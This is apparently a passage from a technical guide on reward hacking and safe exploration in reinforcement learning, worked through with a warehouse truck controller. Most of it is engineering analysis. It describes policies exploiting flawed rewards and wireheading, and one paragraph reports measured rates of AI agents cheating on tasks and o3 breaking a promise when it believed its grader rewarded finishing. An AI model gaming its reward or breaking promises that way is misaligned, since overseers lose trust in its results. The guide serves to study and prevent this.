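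Even the corrected theorem is of little practical use to an engineer. The small version of the truck's controller, with 1,000 states and five actions, has about 10⁶⁹⁹ policies that always choose the same action in the same state. The theorem guarantees that some imperfect but unhackable reward exists for this set, but it does not show that the team's reward is one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves a matching impossibility result for policies that exploit errors in a learned model of their surroundings, but finds no equivalent guarantee for finite sets of policies. A team that trains its truck in a learned simulator therefore has to deal with both reward hacking and policies that exploit the simulator's errors.

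The impossibility result establishes that a harmful trade exists, but not how large it is or whether training would find it. In the delivery example, the loss is half a point. The definition is also symmetrical, so it counts excellent policies that the proxy undervalues as well as bad ones it overvalues, although the first kind is much less worrying. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and that their definition is arguably too strict.

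Practically every written reward is hackable, so an assessor has little reason to reject a component on that ground alone, but has reason to reject any claim that careful design has made reward hacking impossible. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to limit the available policies, limit the optimisation, or use methods that do not maximise a reward. They recommend using learned rewards to produce a policy in a controlled setting, where people can validate it before release.

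### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers introduce some flaws into the reward when they try to speed up learning. A truck rewarded only for delivering a pallet may drive at random for hours before it receives any reward. Designers therefore add bonuses for progress, a practice called reward shaping.

Suppose the reward function gives the truck half a point for each metre it moves towards its destination and subtracts nothing for moving away. The truck can then collect points by repeatedly driving five metres forward and five metres back. At two metres per second, each loop takes five seconds, earns 2.5 points and loses 0.5 to the time penalty, so five loops earn as much as a delivery.

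Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that one form of bonus avoids this. The designers give every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and pay the discounted change in potential at each step from *s* to *s′*:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For the truck, Φ could be −0.5 times the remaining distance in metres. Leaving discounting aside, five metres forward then earns 2.5 points and five metres back costs 2.5, so the loop earns nothing. The general proof adds up the bonuses over a whole task:

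$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. If the designers set the potential to zero wherever a task can end, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains, which depends on where the truck starts and not on what it does. For a truck that starts 20 metres from its destination, every policy's return rises by 10 points, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The potential must be zero at every ending, including collisions and time limits. Otherwise the bonuses make some endings more attractive than others.

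*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes potential-based reward shaping as "safe", meaning that the bonuses do not harm learning, not that they protect people. The bonuses do not change which policy is best under the original reward, so if that policy hacks the reward, it is still the best policy with the bonuses.

This also means that a potential cannot make the best policy safer. If the team writes "keep away from people" as a potential, the truck may learn faster, but the best policy stays the same. A penalty meant to change that policy has to be part of the reward itself and needs the same scrutiny as the rest of the reward.

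Unsafe shaping is common. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and judged that 13 used shaping and two more arguably did. The rewards encouraged habits such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. These usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably. They recommend rewarding outcomes instead of ways to achieve them.

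### Staying close to a known controller

A bonus for staying in lane works for ordinary driving but fails in situations its designers did not anticipate. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this observation. The definition starts with a base policy, such as an existing controller or typical human driving. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

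This is less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition and gives a team a practical threshold. Under this threshold, a mediocre learned truck controller that is better than the old one would not count as reward hacking.

In one task, a few automated cars help regulate traffic joining a highway. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Among ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The cars trained to maximize average speed blocked the on-ramp, so highway traffic moved freely while drivers on the ramp waited indefinitely.

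The remedy is to subtract a penalty for departing from the base policy. The penalty depends on the χ² divergence, a measure of how differently two policies distribute their time over states and actions. For a new policy π, let *p*(*s*, *a*) be the share of its discounted time that it spends taking action *a* in state *s*, and let *q*(*s*, *a*) be the base policy's share. Then χ² is the average of *p*/*q* − 1 over the new policy's experience. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

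$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\Big(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

Here *r* is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, and each Δ is the new policy's gain over the base policy in one of the rewards, measured in that reward's standard deviations.

Suppose tight turns make up 0.1% of the old truck controller's experience and 5% of the new one's, and the controllers otherwise behave alike. Then χ² is about 2.4. With a correlation of 0.9, the square root is about 0.68, so the proxy reward has to rise by more than 0.68 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any improvement in the true reward. If the old controller never took a tight turn, there is no guarantee, because the proof covers only states and actions that occur under the base policy.

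Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on the traffic task and four others: setting lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic, dosing insulin for simulated diabetes patients, training a language model on human preferences, and watering tomatoes in a small grid. The flawed reward for the pandemic task left out the political consequences of lockdowns. The one for the insulin task put the price of insulin ahead of patients' health, and the one for the tomato task rewarded the robot for standing in a sprinkler from which every plant looked watered. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs for the four control tasks. Higher (less negative) values are better.

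| Task | Base policy | Proxy only | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy alone was worse than the base policy every time, and adding the penalty always improved the result. The penalised policy achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task.

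A simpler penalty compares the two policies' choices in each state and ignores where those choices lead. It did not improve on the base policy in the insulin task. A slightly smaller dose at each step differs little from the base policy's choice, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a truck that steers two centimetres closer to a rack at every step could drift far from the base policy's path.

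These results show that the method can work on control problems, but the reported figures use the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward for each task. A real team doesn't have the true reward and would have to estimate *r*, for example by asking experts to rate recorded situations. The guarantee also applies only to averages. A truck's new controller could beat the old one on average and still cause fatal accidents more often, so the bound can't replace a failure rate per hour.

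Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy against the worst reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. If the true reward is assumed to be a weighted sum of known features, their method also identifies which weights would hurt the policy most. This is useful to an assessor, who might learn that the truck's policy is most vulnerable on side clearance. In five test environments, their policies had better worst-case returns than those of Laidlaw and colleagues. However, their formula guarantees an improvement over the base policy in exactly the same cases as the older one, so the threshold for the truck would still be 0.68.

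Changing the reward is another option. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a proxy reward and proves, under its assumptions, that the best policy for the repaired reward is no worse than the base policy.

More capable learners still have this problem. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often general-purpose AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and notes that the margins of error are wide. A low rate does not show why a model behaves well. To test this, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring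 Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, trained copies of a model on invented documents that made opposite claims about what its grader, the program that scores it, rewards. One task required the model to promise not to use a certain tool and then tempted it to break the promise. According to their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a late version of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so further training had made the model's honesty depend more on what it had learned about its grader.

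### Reviewing the reward before training

A team can find many flaws in a reward before training. Knox and colleagues provide eight checks, which complement the guide words from the hazard analysis. Failing any of the first four shows a problem with the reward, and failing any of the last four is a warning. Most of the published driving rewards they examined failed each of the first three. The truck findings are invented.

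| Check | What the team might find on the truck |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | A bonus for each metre of progress, with no deduction for driving back |
| Ranking that people would reject | The tight turn past a worker scores 0.29 points more than the wide one |
| Unacceptable appetite for risk | Attempting a delivery pays even with a 9% chance of a collision |
| Loopholes that training can find | Each time the forks set down the same pallet, it counts as a delivery |
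| Missing outcome | Damage to racks and goods costs nothing |
| Outcome counted twice | Lost time reduces the score, and so does late delivery |
| Tuning by trial and error | The team raised a penalty until the truck looked careful in simulation |
| Incomplete description | Nobody recorded the discount factor or the length of a time step |

The third check takes only arithmetic. A delivery earns 10 points and a collision loses 100. If a collision also prevents the delivery, a trip with collision probability *p* earns an average of 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* points more than staying parked for the same time. The difference is positive until *p* reaches about 9%.

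If the warehouse accepted at most one collision in 10 million trips, the penalty for a collision would have to be about 100 million points. The difference in reward between a quick delivery and a slow one would be negligible by comparison. The team would also need a simulator accurate enough to reproduce events that happen once in 10 million trips. The reward is therefore a poor way to enforce the collision limit.

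*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it impractical to check by hand whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour in a domain as complex as driving, and suggests starting from programs that generate critical scenarios automatically.

Software can also prove some properties of a reward. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a car's reward as an automaton (a diagram of states and permitted transitions) that ranks safety above progress and progress above comfort. A model checker, a program that explores every possible sequence of states, then tests whether gains in progress or comfort can outweigh a loss of safety. For the truck, this would expose the shortcut through the pedestrian aisle, but it would expose the scanner's blind spot only if the model of the truck included it.

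### Measuring safety outside the reward

During training, the team needs safety metrics that are not part of the reward. Once a metric is part of the reward, training also exploits its errors, so it is no longer an independent check. The team can still add safety penalties to the reward, as long as it pairs each one with a separate measurement.

A rising count of the supervisor's interventions is a sign that the policy is driving dangerously when the count is kept separate from the reward. But if the reward subtracts points for each intervention, the policy can lower the count either by driving more carefully or by keeping people where the supervisor's sensors miss them.

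The best measures come from a different source than the reward. In simulation, the team can calculate the distance to every person on all sides of the truck, regardless of what the scanner detects. For a policy that gradually switches from wide turns to tight ones, the table uses the figures from the hazard analysis to show how many people are within a metre of the truck per 1,000 corners.

| Share of tight turns | Change in reward per corner | People counted by the scanner | People counted by the simulator |
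|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 30% | +0.09 | 15 | 20 |
| 80% | +0.23 | 6 | 20 |
| 100% | +0.29 | 2 | 20 |

The simulator's count stays at 20 while the scanner's count falls. Both counts cover the same simulated encounters, so the growing gap is not due to chance and shows that the scanner is missing more of them. An engineer who had only the reward and the scanner's count would conclude that the truck was getting quicker and safer. The team can replay each encounter that the scanner missed and see where the person was standing. A second measure, such as the smallest side clearance, would show that people are also ending up closer to the truck.

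The team has to make these comparisons often. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the true reward first rose along with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A check halfway through such a run would have shown no problem. The team should save the policy at regular intervals and measure each saved version with random exploration switched off, since random actions could hide a learned habit or look like one.

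### Searching for exploits

Ordinary training finds only some of the ways to exploit a reward, and a later run may find others. The team can search for them by training a second policy, the attacker, which is used only in simulation. The attacker's reward is the truck's normal reward plus a bonus for every close pass. After training, the team compares the attacker with the normal policy using the normal reward alone. If the attacker scores higher and passes closer to people, the normal reward favours the more dangerous policy. Even a slightly lower score is a warning, because training could produce the same behaviour with little loss of reward.

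Unlike a search for low scores, this search can find the tight turn, but it depends on the chosen safety measure. An attacker rewarded for close passes will not search for ways to drop pallets, so the team needs a separate attacker for each hazardous event.

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists six categories of reward hacking that the team can use to widen its search. Two of them are exploiting bugs in the environment and interfering with the mechanism that produces the reward. For example, if the simulator checks for contact only ten times a second, a truck moving at two metres per second travels 20 centimetres between checks and could clip someone's foot without registering a collision. The truck could interfere with the reward by nudging a rack until the sensor registers a pallet. A third category is "wireheading", in which a learner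 modifies its own reward processing. For a small controller, the team can rule this out by making sure the controller cannot write to the program that calculates the reward.

If a search finds nothing, the reward may be good or the search may be weak. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) offers a way to tell the difference by planting loopholes in computing tasks for AI agents, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. The truck's team could do the same in a copy of its simulator, for example by making one rack sensor count every pallet twice and one wall invisible to the scanner. If the team plants ten loopholes and its attackers find seven, the search has missed three. The search will probably find a smaller share of the real flaws, because the team can plant only the kinds of loophole it has already thought of.

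### Deciding when to stop

Stopping rules work best if the team writes them before training, when nobody has yet seen an impressive score. For the truck, four rules could apply, with invented thresholds:

- Stop if the simulator counts at least 10% more close passes than the scanner.
- Stop if the smallest side clearance falls below its value under the old controller while the reward rises.
- Stop if the reward jumps by more than a fifth between two saved versions, until somebody has watched the new behaviour and can explain it.
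- Stop if the truck spends more than 1% of its time in situations that the old controller met less than once in 10,000 steps.

The last rule is a simple substitute for the χ² penalty. It will sometimes stop a run because the truck has found a better route, but losing a few hours of simulation is less serious than releasing a dangerous policy to the whole fleet.

After stopping training, the team should find the cause before resuming. Lowering a reward weight and resuming from the latest version leaves the learned behaviour in the policy, and further training may preserve it. It is safer to correct the reward, repeat the review and retrain from a version saved before the two measures diverged. If no such version exists, the team has to restart training from the beginning.

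Retraining until a policy passes the checks raises the risk of releasing a flawed one. Suppose a flawed policy has a one in ten chance of passing all the checks by luck. If the team retrains independently without fixing the underlying flaw, the chance that a flawed policy passes within 20 attempts is 88%. Choosing among attempts in this way optimises for passing the safety checks, even though they were never part of the reward. The team should therefore record every attempt, including the abandoned ones, and keep one set of simulated encounters and measurements unused until it has chosen the policy it wants to release.

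## Training without dangerous exploration

Each time the team retrains the truck's controller from scratch, the controller has to try actions before it has learned which ones to avoid, so its early driving is almost random. Over twenty attempts, the truck goes through this phase twenty times, and whether anyone gets hurt depends mostly on where it is driving.

### The conflict in TR 5469

Clause 8.4.3.2 of TR 5469, as reproduced by the Bureau of Indian Standards, is a single paragraph, mainly about the conflict that came up in the hazard analysis. Safety rules enforced during training also keep the component from learning about danger. Suppose a supervisor on the practice floor always stops the truck two metres from a person. The training data then contain nothing about what happens at one metre, so the policy's choice between braking and steering there is little better than a guess. Without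 the rule, the truck can gain this experience only by endangering somebody.

The clause also covers software that doesn't control a moving machine, such as a learned program that sets the charging current for the trucks' batteries. Designers typically reward exploration because it gives a system new chances to learn, so this program would have an incentive to try unusual currents, and a series of high ones could start a fire. People don't think to put physical barriers around software, which may be why the clause gives this kind of exploration so much weight.

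TR 5469 suggests two remedies for reward hacking but none for unsafe exploration. It comes closest when it objects to a random explorer that is not "properly disconnected from the dangerous process". A sensible team would start with the options that disconnect the learner completely, and connect it to real machinery only for what it can't learn otherwise. That gives the following order of preference.

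| Where the truck learns | What a wrong action can harm | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Nothing | The truck can hit simulated people thousands of times and learn from it | The simulator differs from the real floor |
| Recorded data | Nothing | The data come from the real floor | They contain only what earlier drivers did |
| Isolated rig | The truck, the rig and anyone who goes inside | Real brakes, sensors and delays | Learning is slow, and there are no real pedestrians |
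| Real warehouse, with a supervisor | People | The surroundings are real | Every dangerous action relies on the supervisor |

### Simulation and the gap to reality

Simulation comes first because it removes the conflict between avoiding danger and learning from it. The truck can drive into a simulated person from every angle, so the team doesn't need a rule that keeps it away from dangerous situations. Simulation is also fast. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) notes that modern simulators compress hours of real experience into minutes on an ordinary graphics processor.

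Training in simulation is complicated by what roboticists call the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and real environments. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from the performance gap, the difference between a policy's results in simulation and in reality. A policy that tolerates the differences between the environments can still perform well on the real robot. But a policy can also learn to exploit the simulator's errors, which can make it dangerous to people near the robot.

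Several of the causes they list would affect a warehouse truck. Simulators rarely model the battery, although a drop in voltage reduces the force the motors can deliver. Friction changes with dirt on the floor, and parts wear. Simulated people are usually simple agents that follow set paths and react to the robot in basic ways. If every simulated picker steps aside when the truck comes within a metre, the quickest way through a crowded aisle is to drive straight at the pickers. Training would produce this behaviour, and the simulator would record no collisions.

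Engineers can look for some of these gaps before release. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends sending identical commands to the simulated and the real machine and comparing the responses, which for the truck might mean 50 braking commands at different loads. It also recommends checking simulated successes against physical outcomes, since a simulator may record a delivery as successful when it would fail in reality. Small errors matter because they grow in a closed loop. Each error leaves the truck slightly away from its simulated position, and its next action starts from there.

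As and colleagues give a bound on the damage. Let *C* be a policy's expected cost, such as its discounted number of close passes, let *D* be the average distance between the simulated and the real next state, and let *L* be the most that expected future cost can change per unit of distance. Then, in simplified form,

$$C_{\text{real}} \le C_{\text{sim}} + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

With γ = 0.99, the fraction multiplies *L* by 99. Suppose the simulated position is wrong by an average of one millimetre per step, which is already very accurate for a simulator, and being a metre nearer to someone can add 0.5 expected close passes. The last term is then 99 × 0.5 × 0.001, or about 0.05. A policy with no close passes in simulation could therefore still average up to 0.05 per run on the real floor. This bound is a worst case, and the true figure may be far lower.

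The usual precaution is domain randomization, in which the team trains on many simulators that differ in friction, mass and other properties. Research by As and colleagues shows that this is not always safe, partly because it averages over the simulators. If nine simulated floors are dry and produce no close passes, and a tenth is wet and produces 0.05 per trip, the average is 0.005. That satisfies a limit of 0.01, but the system could exceed the limit if the real floor is wet.

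The SPiDR method adds a penalty to the cost wherever the simulators predict different outcomes. Hard braking gives very different results on wet and dry floors, so the truck would learn to avoid situations that require it. On two real robots, policies trained this way stayed within their cost limits without any training on the hardware, and did better than the alternatives in both safety and performance. The method is easy to add to existing training, but it can only detect differences that arise from what the team chose to vary. If the pickers step aside in every simulator, the predictions match and the method adds no penalty for driving at people.

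### Recorded data and the isolated rig

A team can develop a better policy without any new driving by training it on logs from human drivers or the old controller. Researchers call this offline reinforcement learning, a narrower term than "offline learning" in TR 5469.

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on two million recorded steps from a simulated navigation task and penalized it for straying from situations the data covered. The policy stayed within its safety limit and performed reasonably well, though later practice improved it. At ten decisions a second, two million steps is about 56 hours of truck driving, which one warehouse could record in a week.

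Those 56 hours would probably contain no near misses. TR 5469 states that "What is not in the data cannot be learned", and careful drivers produce very little data about danger. This is the same conflict as in the clause, except that the drivers' caution, rather than the safety rule, limits the data. Recorded data are therefore suitable for learning ordinary driving, and they are also the best material for correcting the simulator.

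On an isolated rig, a real truck practises on a fenced floor with dummies in place of people. Egawa and Mariani point out that cost and time limit physical tests far more than simulation, but that physical tests can reveal what is hard to simulate, such as the effect of hardware delays on feedback loops. A truck moving at two metres per second travels another 20 centimetres if its reaction is unexpectedly delayed by a tenth of a second. *FAITH* describes a small version of such a rig, in which a humanoid robot kept its balance after a push while avoiding boxes that represented a protected region. Its hardware tests were demonstrations without safety statistics, as is common in this research.

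One of the rig's remaining hazards comes from the learning method. Most algorithms learn in episodes and need someone or something to return the machine to the start each time. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, mention these resets as a practical difficulty of their own method. Resets can also expose people to danger. If a technician resets the truck after each of 300 episodes a day, they enter the danger zone 300 times and rely on the gate switch every time. It is better to let a conventional controller drive the truck back and to mount the dummies on rails.

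For the battery program, a rig might be one battery in a fireproof cabinet with a separate temperature cut-out.

### A budget for average cost

Once real hardware is involved, the choice of learning algorithm matters too. Researchers usually express safety through a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It keeps the reward and adds a cost *c*ₜ at each step, for example 1 for a close pass and 0 otherwise. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return whose expected cost stays within a budget *B*:

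$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le B$$

Here *J*ᵣ is the expected return. The team no longer has to guess how many points a close pass should lose. It states how many close passes it will accept, and the algorithm finds the penalty. The common way to do this, which *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) sets out, uses a Lagrange multiplier λ, a penalty per unit of cost that training adjusts:

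$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - B\big)$$

The training loop alternates between two updates. The learner improves the policy on the adjusted reward *r* − λ*c*, as if it were an ordinary reward. Then it measures the policy's average cost and changes the penalty by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - B)\big)$$

so the penalty rises while the policy is over budget and falls when it is under.

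Suppose the truck has only two driving styles. The quick one earns 10 points a trip with 0.05 close passes on average, and the careful one earns 9.6 points with 0.001. The budget is 0.01 close passes a trip, λ starts at 0 and η is 20. The careful style scores higher once λ exceeds about 8.2. Until then the truck drives quickly, and each update adds 20 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.8 to λ, so the truck switches styles after 11 updates. If each update uses 1,000 trips, the truck makes about 550 close passes before it first drives carefully.

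The loop doesn't settle on careful driving either. That style is under budget, so λ falls by 0.18 per update, and after four updates the quick style scores higher again. From then on, about every fifth or sixth batch is quick driving, and the average over all batches matches the budget of 0.01. Real learners have more than two styles and change more smoothly, but they can overshoot in the same way.

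Given unlimited data, the method is guaranteed to reach the best policy within budget, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that the policy can break the limit during learning, while the multiplier is still adapting. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), a more complicated alternative, estimates before each update whether the new policy will stay within budget and shrinks the update if not. This estimate is only a local approximation, and it still concerns an average.

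### What an average limit allows

Functional safety limits the hourly frequency of each hazardous event, and the limit applies whenever people are exposed. A constraint on average cost is weaker in several ways, even apart from the violations during training.

Discounting the cost in a safety constraint can make the constraint too lenient about later collisions. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and ten steps a second, a collision 30 seconds into a trip is weighted by 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. If a collision has a cost of 1 and the limit on expected discounted cost is 0.01, a policy with a 20% chance of hitting someone at that moment is within the limit. The team can remove this flaw by not discounting the cost.

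Another problem comes from adding the costs of different types of events together. If a close pass costs 1 and a collision costs 100, a budget of 0.01 per trip allows one close pass in 100 trips or one collision in 10,000. At 20 trips an hour, the budget allows a collision every 500 hours. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains that CMDPs can have a separate cost and limit for each type of event. The team should therefore set separate limits for collisions and close passes.

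The budget would then have to be tiny. At 20 trips an hour, one collision per million hours is one in 20 million trips. The loop adjusts its penalty by comparing the measured collision rate with the budget, but over any practical number of trips that rate would be either zero or thousands of times too high.

Published budgets are far from that level. *SB-TRPO* (2025) found that the amount of violation an algorithm needs to learn at all varies from about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks to well below 1 on simpler ones. A budget chosen to allow learning is unrelated to what people would tolerate. The paper argues for a budget of exactly zero. Since costs cannot be negative, an average of zero means that unsafe events have probability zero, so this would close the gap in theory. Oh and colleagues make a similar argument, because an average can meet its limit and "still permit rare but catastrophic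 failures". Neither argument helps during training unless something prevents the first violation.

Wendl and colleagues write that a CMDP also prevents reward hacking, because it keeps safety separate from the objective and the policy can't trade safety for performance. That is true only if the cost measures the actual harm. If the truck's cost counts the people its scanner detects within a metre, the tight turn lowers the cost without making anyone safer. The constraint would then push training towards the dangerous turn more strongly than the old penalty did.

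### Shields during training

A shield or barrier replaces dangerous actions before they reach the motors, so it can prevent the first violation as well as later ones. In simulated-car experiments by Oh and colleagues, a look-ahead filter prevented every violation. They also counted the violations of unfiltered methods over the same number of training steps (100,000 on one task and 150,000 on the other).

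CPO, which is designed to limit violations, had the most of any method on the task of driving to a goal, including a standard algorithm whose only safety measure was ending the episode after a violation. On the task of driving in a circle as fast as possible, the standard algorithm had more violations than CPO. The zero-violation filter also sped up learning on the circle task, because the car spent no time on actions that would have ended at the wall.

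These are good results for shields, but the count begins only after the researchers had built the filter. They trained its fallback manoeuvre in a simulator, where crashes do no harm, and the filter also used a simulator to test actions. In a real warehouse, it would have no exact simulator for checking actions ten times a second.

Other recent work measured how much a barrier helps when the policy it constrains is poor or the hazards move. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) tested a barrier on a deliberately undertrained driving policy, which behaves much like one still in training. *SAGE* (2026) studied simulated human–robot collaboration, and *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tested a shield for robot policies that act on camera images and instructions in everyday language.

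| Test | Without a filter | With a filter |
|---|---|---|
| *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning*: four traffic scenarios, five runs each | 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 collisions per run | None |
| *SAGE*: steps in collision | 127.5 per 1,000 | 1.9 per 1,000; 0.5 with the best training method |
| *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*: episodes with a collision | 65.62% | 27.27% |

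Part of the large spread comes from the easiest case, the traffic scenarios, where road boundaries are fixed and the barrier could use their exact positions. Around moving hazards, more than a quarter of episodes still ended in a collision. Counting only recorded contact between robot and hazard lowers the figures to 53.85% without the shield and 13.17% with it.

*SAGE* reports 0.5 steps in collision per 1,000, which at ten steps a second is 18 every hour. Adding the filter to a standard algorithm cut the success rate from 67.3% to 59.3%, and the robots dropped their load 37.4% of the time. With the best training method, success rose to 71.0% and drops fell to 20.8%.

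Errors in the model of the machine also let violations through. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) kept violations close to zero during training on a range of robot tasks, and usually below those of competing methods, except in the first few rounds. Violations in those rounds are especially concerning on a real floor because the learner knows least then. In air hockey, where the robot moved faster, the paper attributes possible small violations to a model that left out motor torques and the low-level controller.

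Using a shield during training brings back the clause's conflict, because the policy never experiences what the shield prevents, as happened with Gadipudi and colleagues' robots. Training first in simulation without a shield, then on hardware with one, avoids most of the problem.

### Starting from a policy known to be safe

A third approach starts with a policy the team already trusts and explores further from it as evidence accumulates. The truck's old controller, which is slow but has a good record, could be the starting policy.

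Wendl and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SOOPER. Before each action from the new policy, it adds the cost already incurred in the episode to a pessimistic forecast of the further cost if the truck took this action and the old controller then took over. If the total reaches the budget, the old controller takes over immediately. The forecast includes a margin for the model's uncertainty about the situation.

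Suppose the budget is 0.01 and the truck has used 0.002 of it when the new policy proposes a faster turn. The turn is forecast to use another 0.005, with an uncertainty margin of 0.004. The total is 0.011, which exceeds the budget, so the old controller drives the turn. After the truck has recorded some slightly slower turns at the same corner, the margin falls to 0.001 and the total to 0.008, so the faster turn can go ahead. A bonus for visiting uncertain situations makes the learner seek out such evidence, which works much better than taking random actions.

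Vignola and colleagues' algorithm, SBSRL, uses many models instead of one margin. It draws a set of models consistent with prior knowledge and the data so far, and accepts a policy only if its predicted cost stays below a slightly tightened limit in every model. It also requires each policy to visit enough uncertain situations, and stops when no safe policy can do so. On both simulated tasks, all training stayed within the limit when the researchers enforced it in every model, but some exceeded it when they enforced it only in the average model.

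Both groups tested their methods on a small remote-controlled race car that made 60 decisions a second and had to reach a goal behind some tyres.

| | Wendl and colleagues | Vignola and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A policy from a simulator | Recorded drives by the real car |
| Repetitions | 5 | 3 |
| Cost during training | Within the limit throughout | Within the limit throughout |
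| Reward | About twice that of the starting policy | Higher than that of the starting policy |

This is the best hardware evidence so far that a machine can explore without breaking a preset limit. However, the limit applies only to expected cost. In Vignola and colleagues' test, the cost was the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions with the tyres, so the car could hit a tyre and stay within its limit. In their simulated tests, Wendl and colleagues generally estimated the cost by averaging batches of 128 runs, which can hide one very bad run. Both papers leave limits on individual dangerous states to future work.

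The proofs also require a starting policy that is safe under every plausible model, and a known bound on how wrong the prior model can be. For the truck, justifying that bound, including for wet floors and crouching pickers, would be most of the work of making a safety argument.

Such a method can also expand only so far. Vignola and colleagues guarantee a near-optimal result only among policies that the learner can reach through a continuous series of safe ones. For example, the old controller might always pass a rack on the left, even though passing it on the right would be just as safe and much quicker. Shifting the route gradually from left to right would lead through the rack, so the learner may never find the better route.

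### How often the supervisor has to act

The last option, learning on the real floor, depends on the supervisor. The number of dangerous actions that exploration produces determines how good the supervisor has to be.

A controller that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If 5% are random, that is 1,800 random actions an hour. Most are harmless because nobody is near. If one in 10,000 would hurt someone unless the supervisor stepped in, the supervisor faces 0.18 demands an hour, or one every five and a half hours. To keep harm below one event per million hours, it may miss at most

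$$\frac{10^{-6}}{0.18} \approx 5.6 \times 10^{-6}$$

of these demands, which is about one in 180,000.

The high-demand column of the SIL table applies to this supervisor, because it would act almost 1,600 times a year if it ran continuously. In the low-demand column, this number would be stricter than SIL 4, which stops at 10⁻⁵. In the high-demand column, fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours is SIL 2.

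King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, explains why the two columns disagree. Suppose a safety function breaks down once in 25 years and engineers test it yearly. With one demand every ten years, the hazardous event occurs about once in 500 years. With 100 demands a year, the same multiplication gives two events a year, which is impossible for a function that breaks only once in 25 years. If *f* is the rate of dangerous breakdowns, *D* the demand rate and *T* the time between tests, the frequency of the event is

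$$H = f\,\big(1 - e^{-DT/2}\big)$$

When demands are frequent, the exponential term vanishes and *H* equals *f*. In King's example from an oil and gas project, correcting the calculation lowered the required level from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

The choice of measure also affects testing. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions*, note that the process-industry standard allows either measure for high-demand functions but contains no guidance on how to choose. In their example, a function with 20 demands a year would need 36 tests a year to meet the probability-based target, and 359 if the tolerable frequency were ten times lower. They call such frequent testing unrealistic and suggest giving credit for successful responses to real demands. On the truck, every dangerous random action tests the supervisor, but an accident occurs if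 the supervisor fails.

So SIL 2 is the right answer for a supervisor that breaks. King's formula assumes that a working function always responds, and a truck's supervisor can be in perfect order and still not detect somebody. The team has to add the two:

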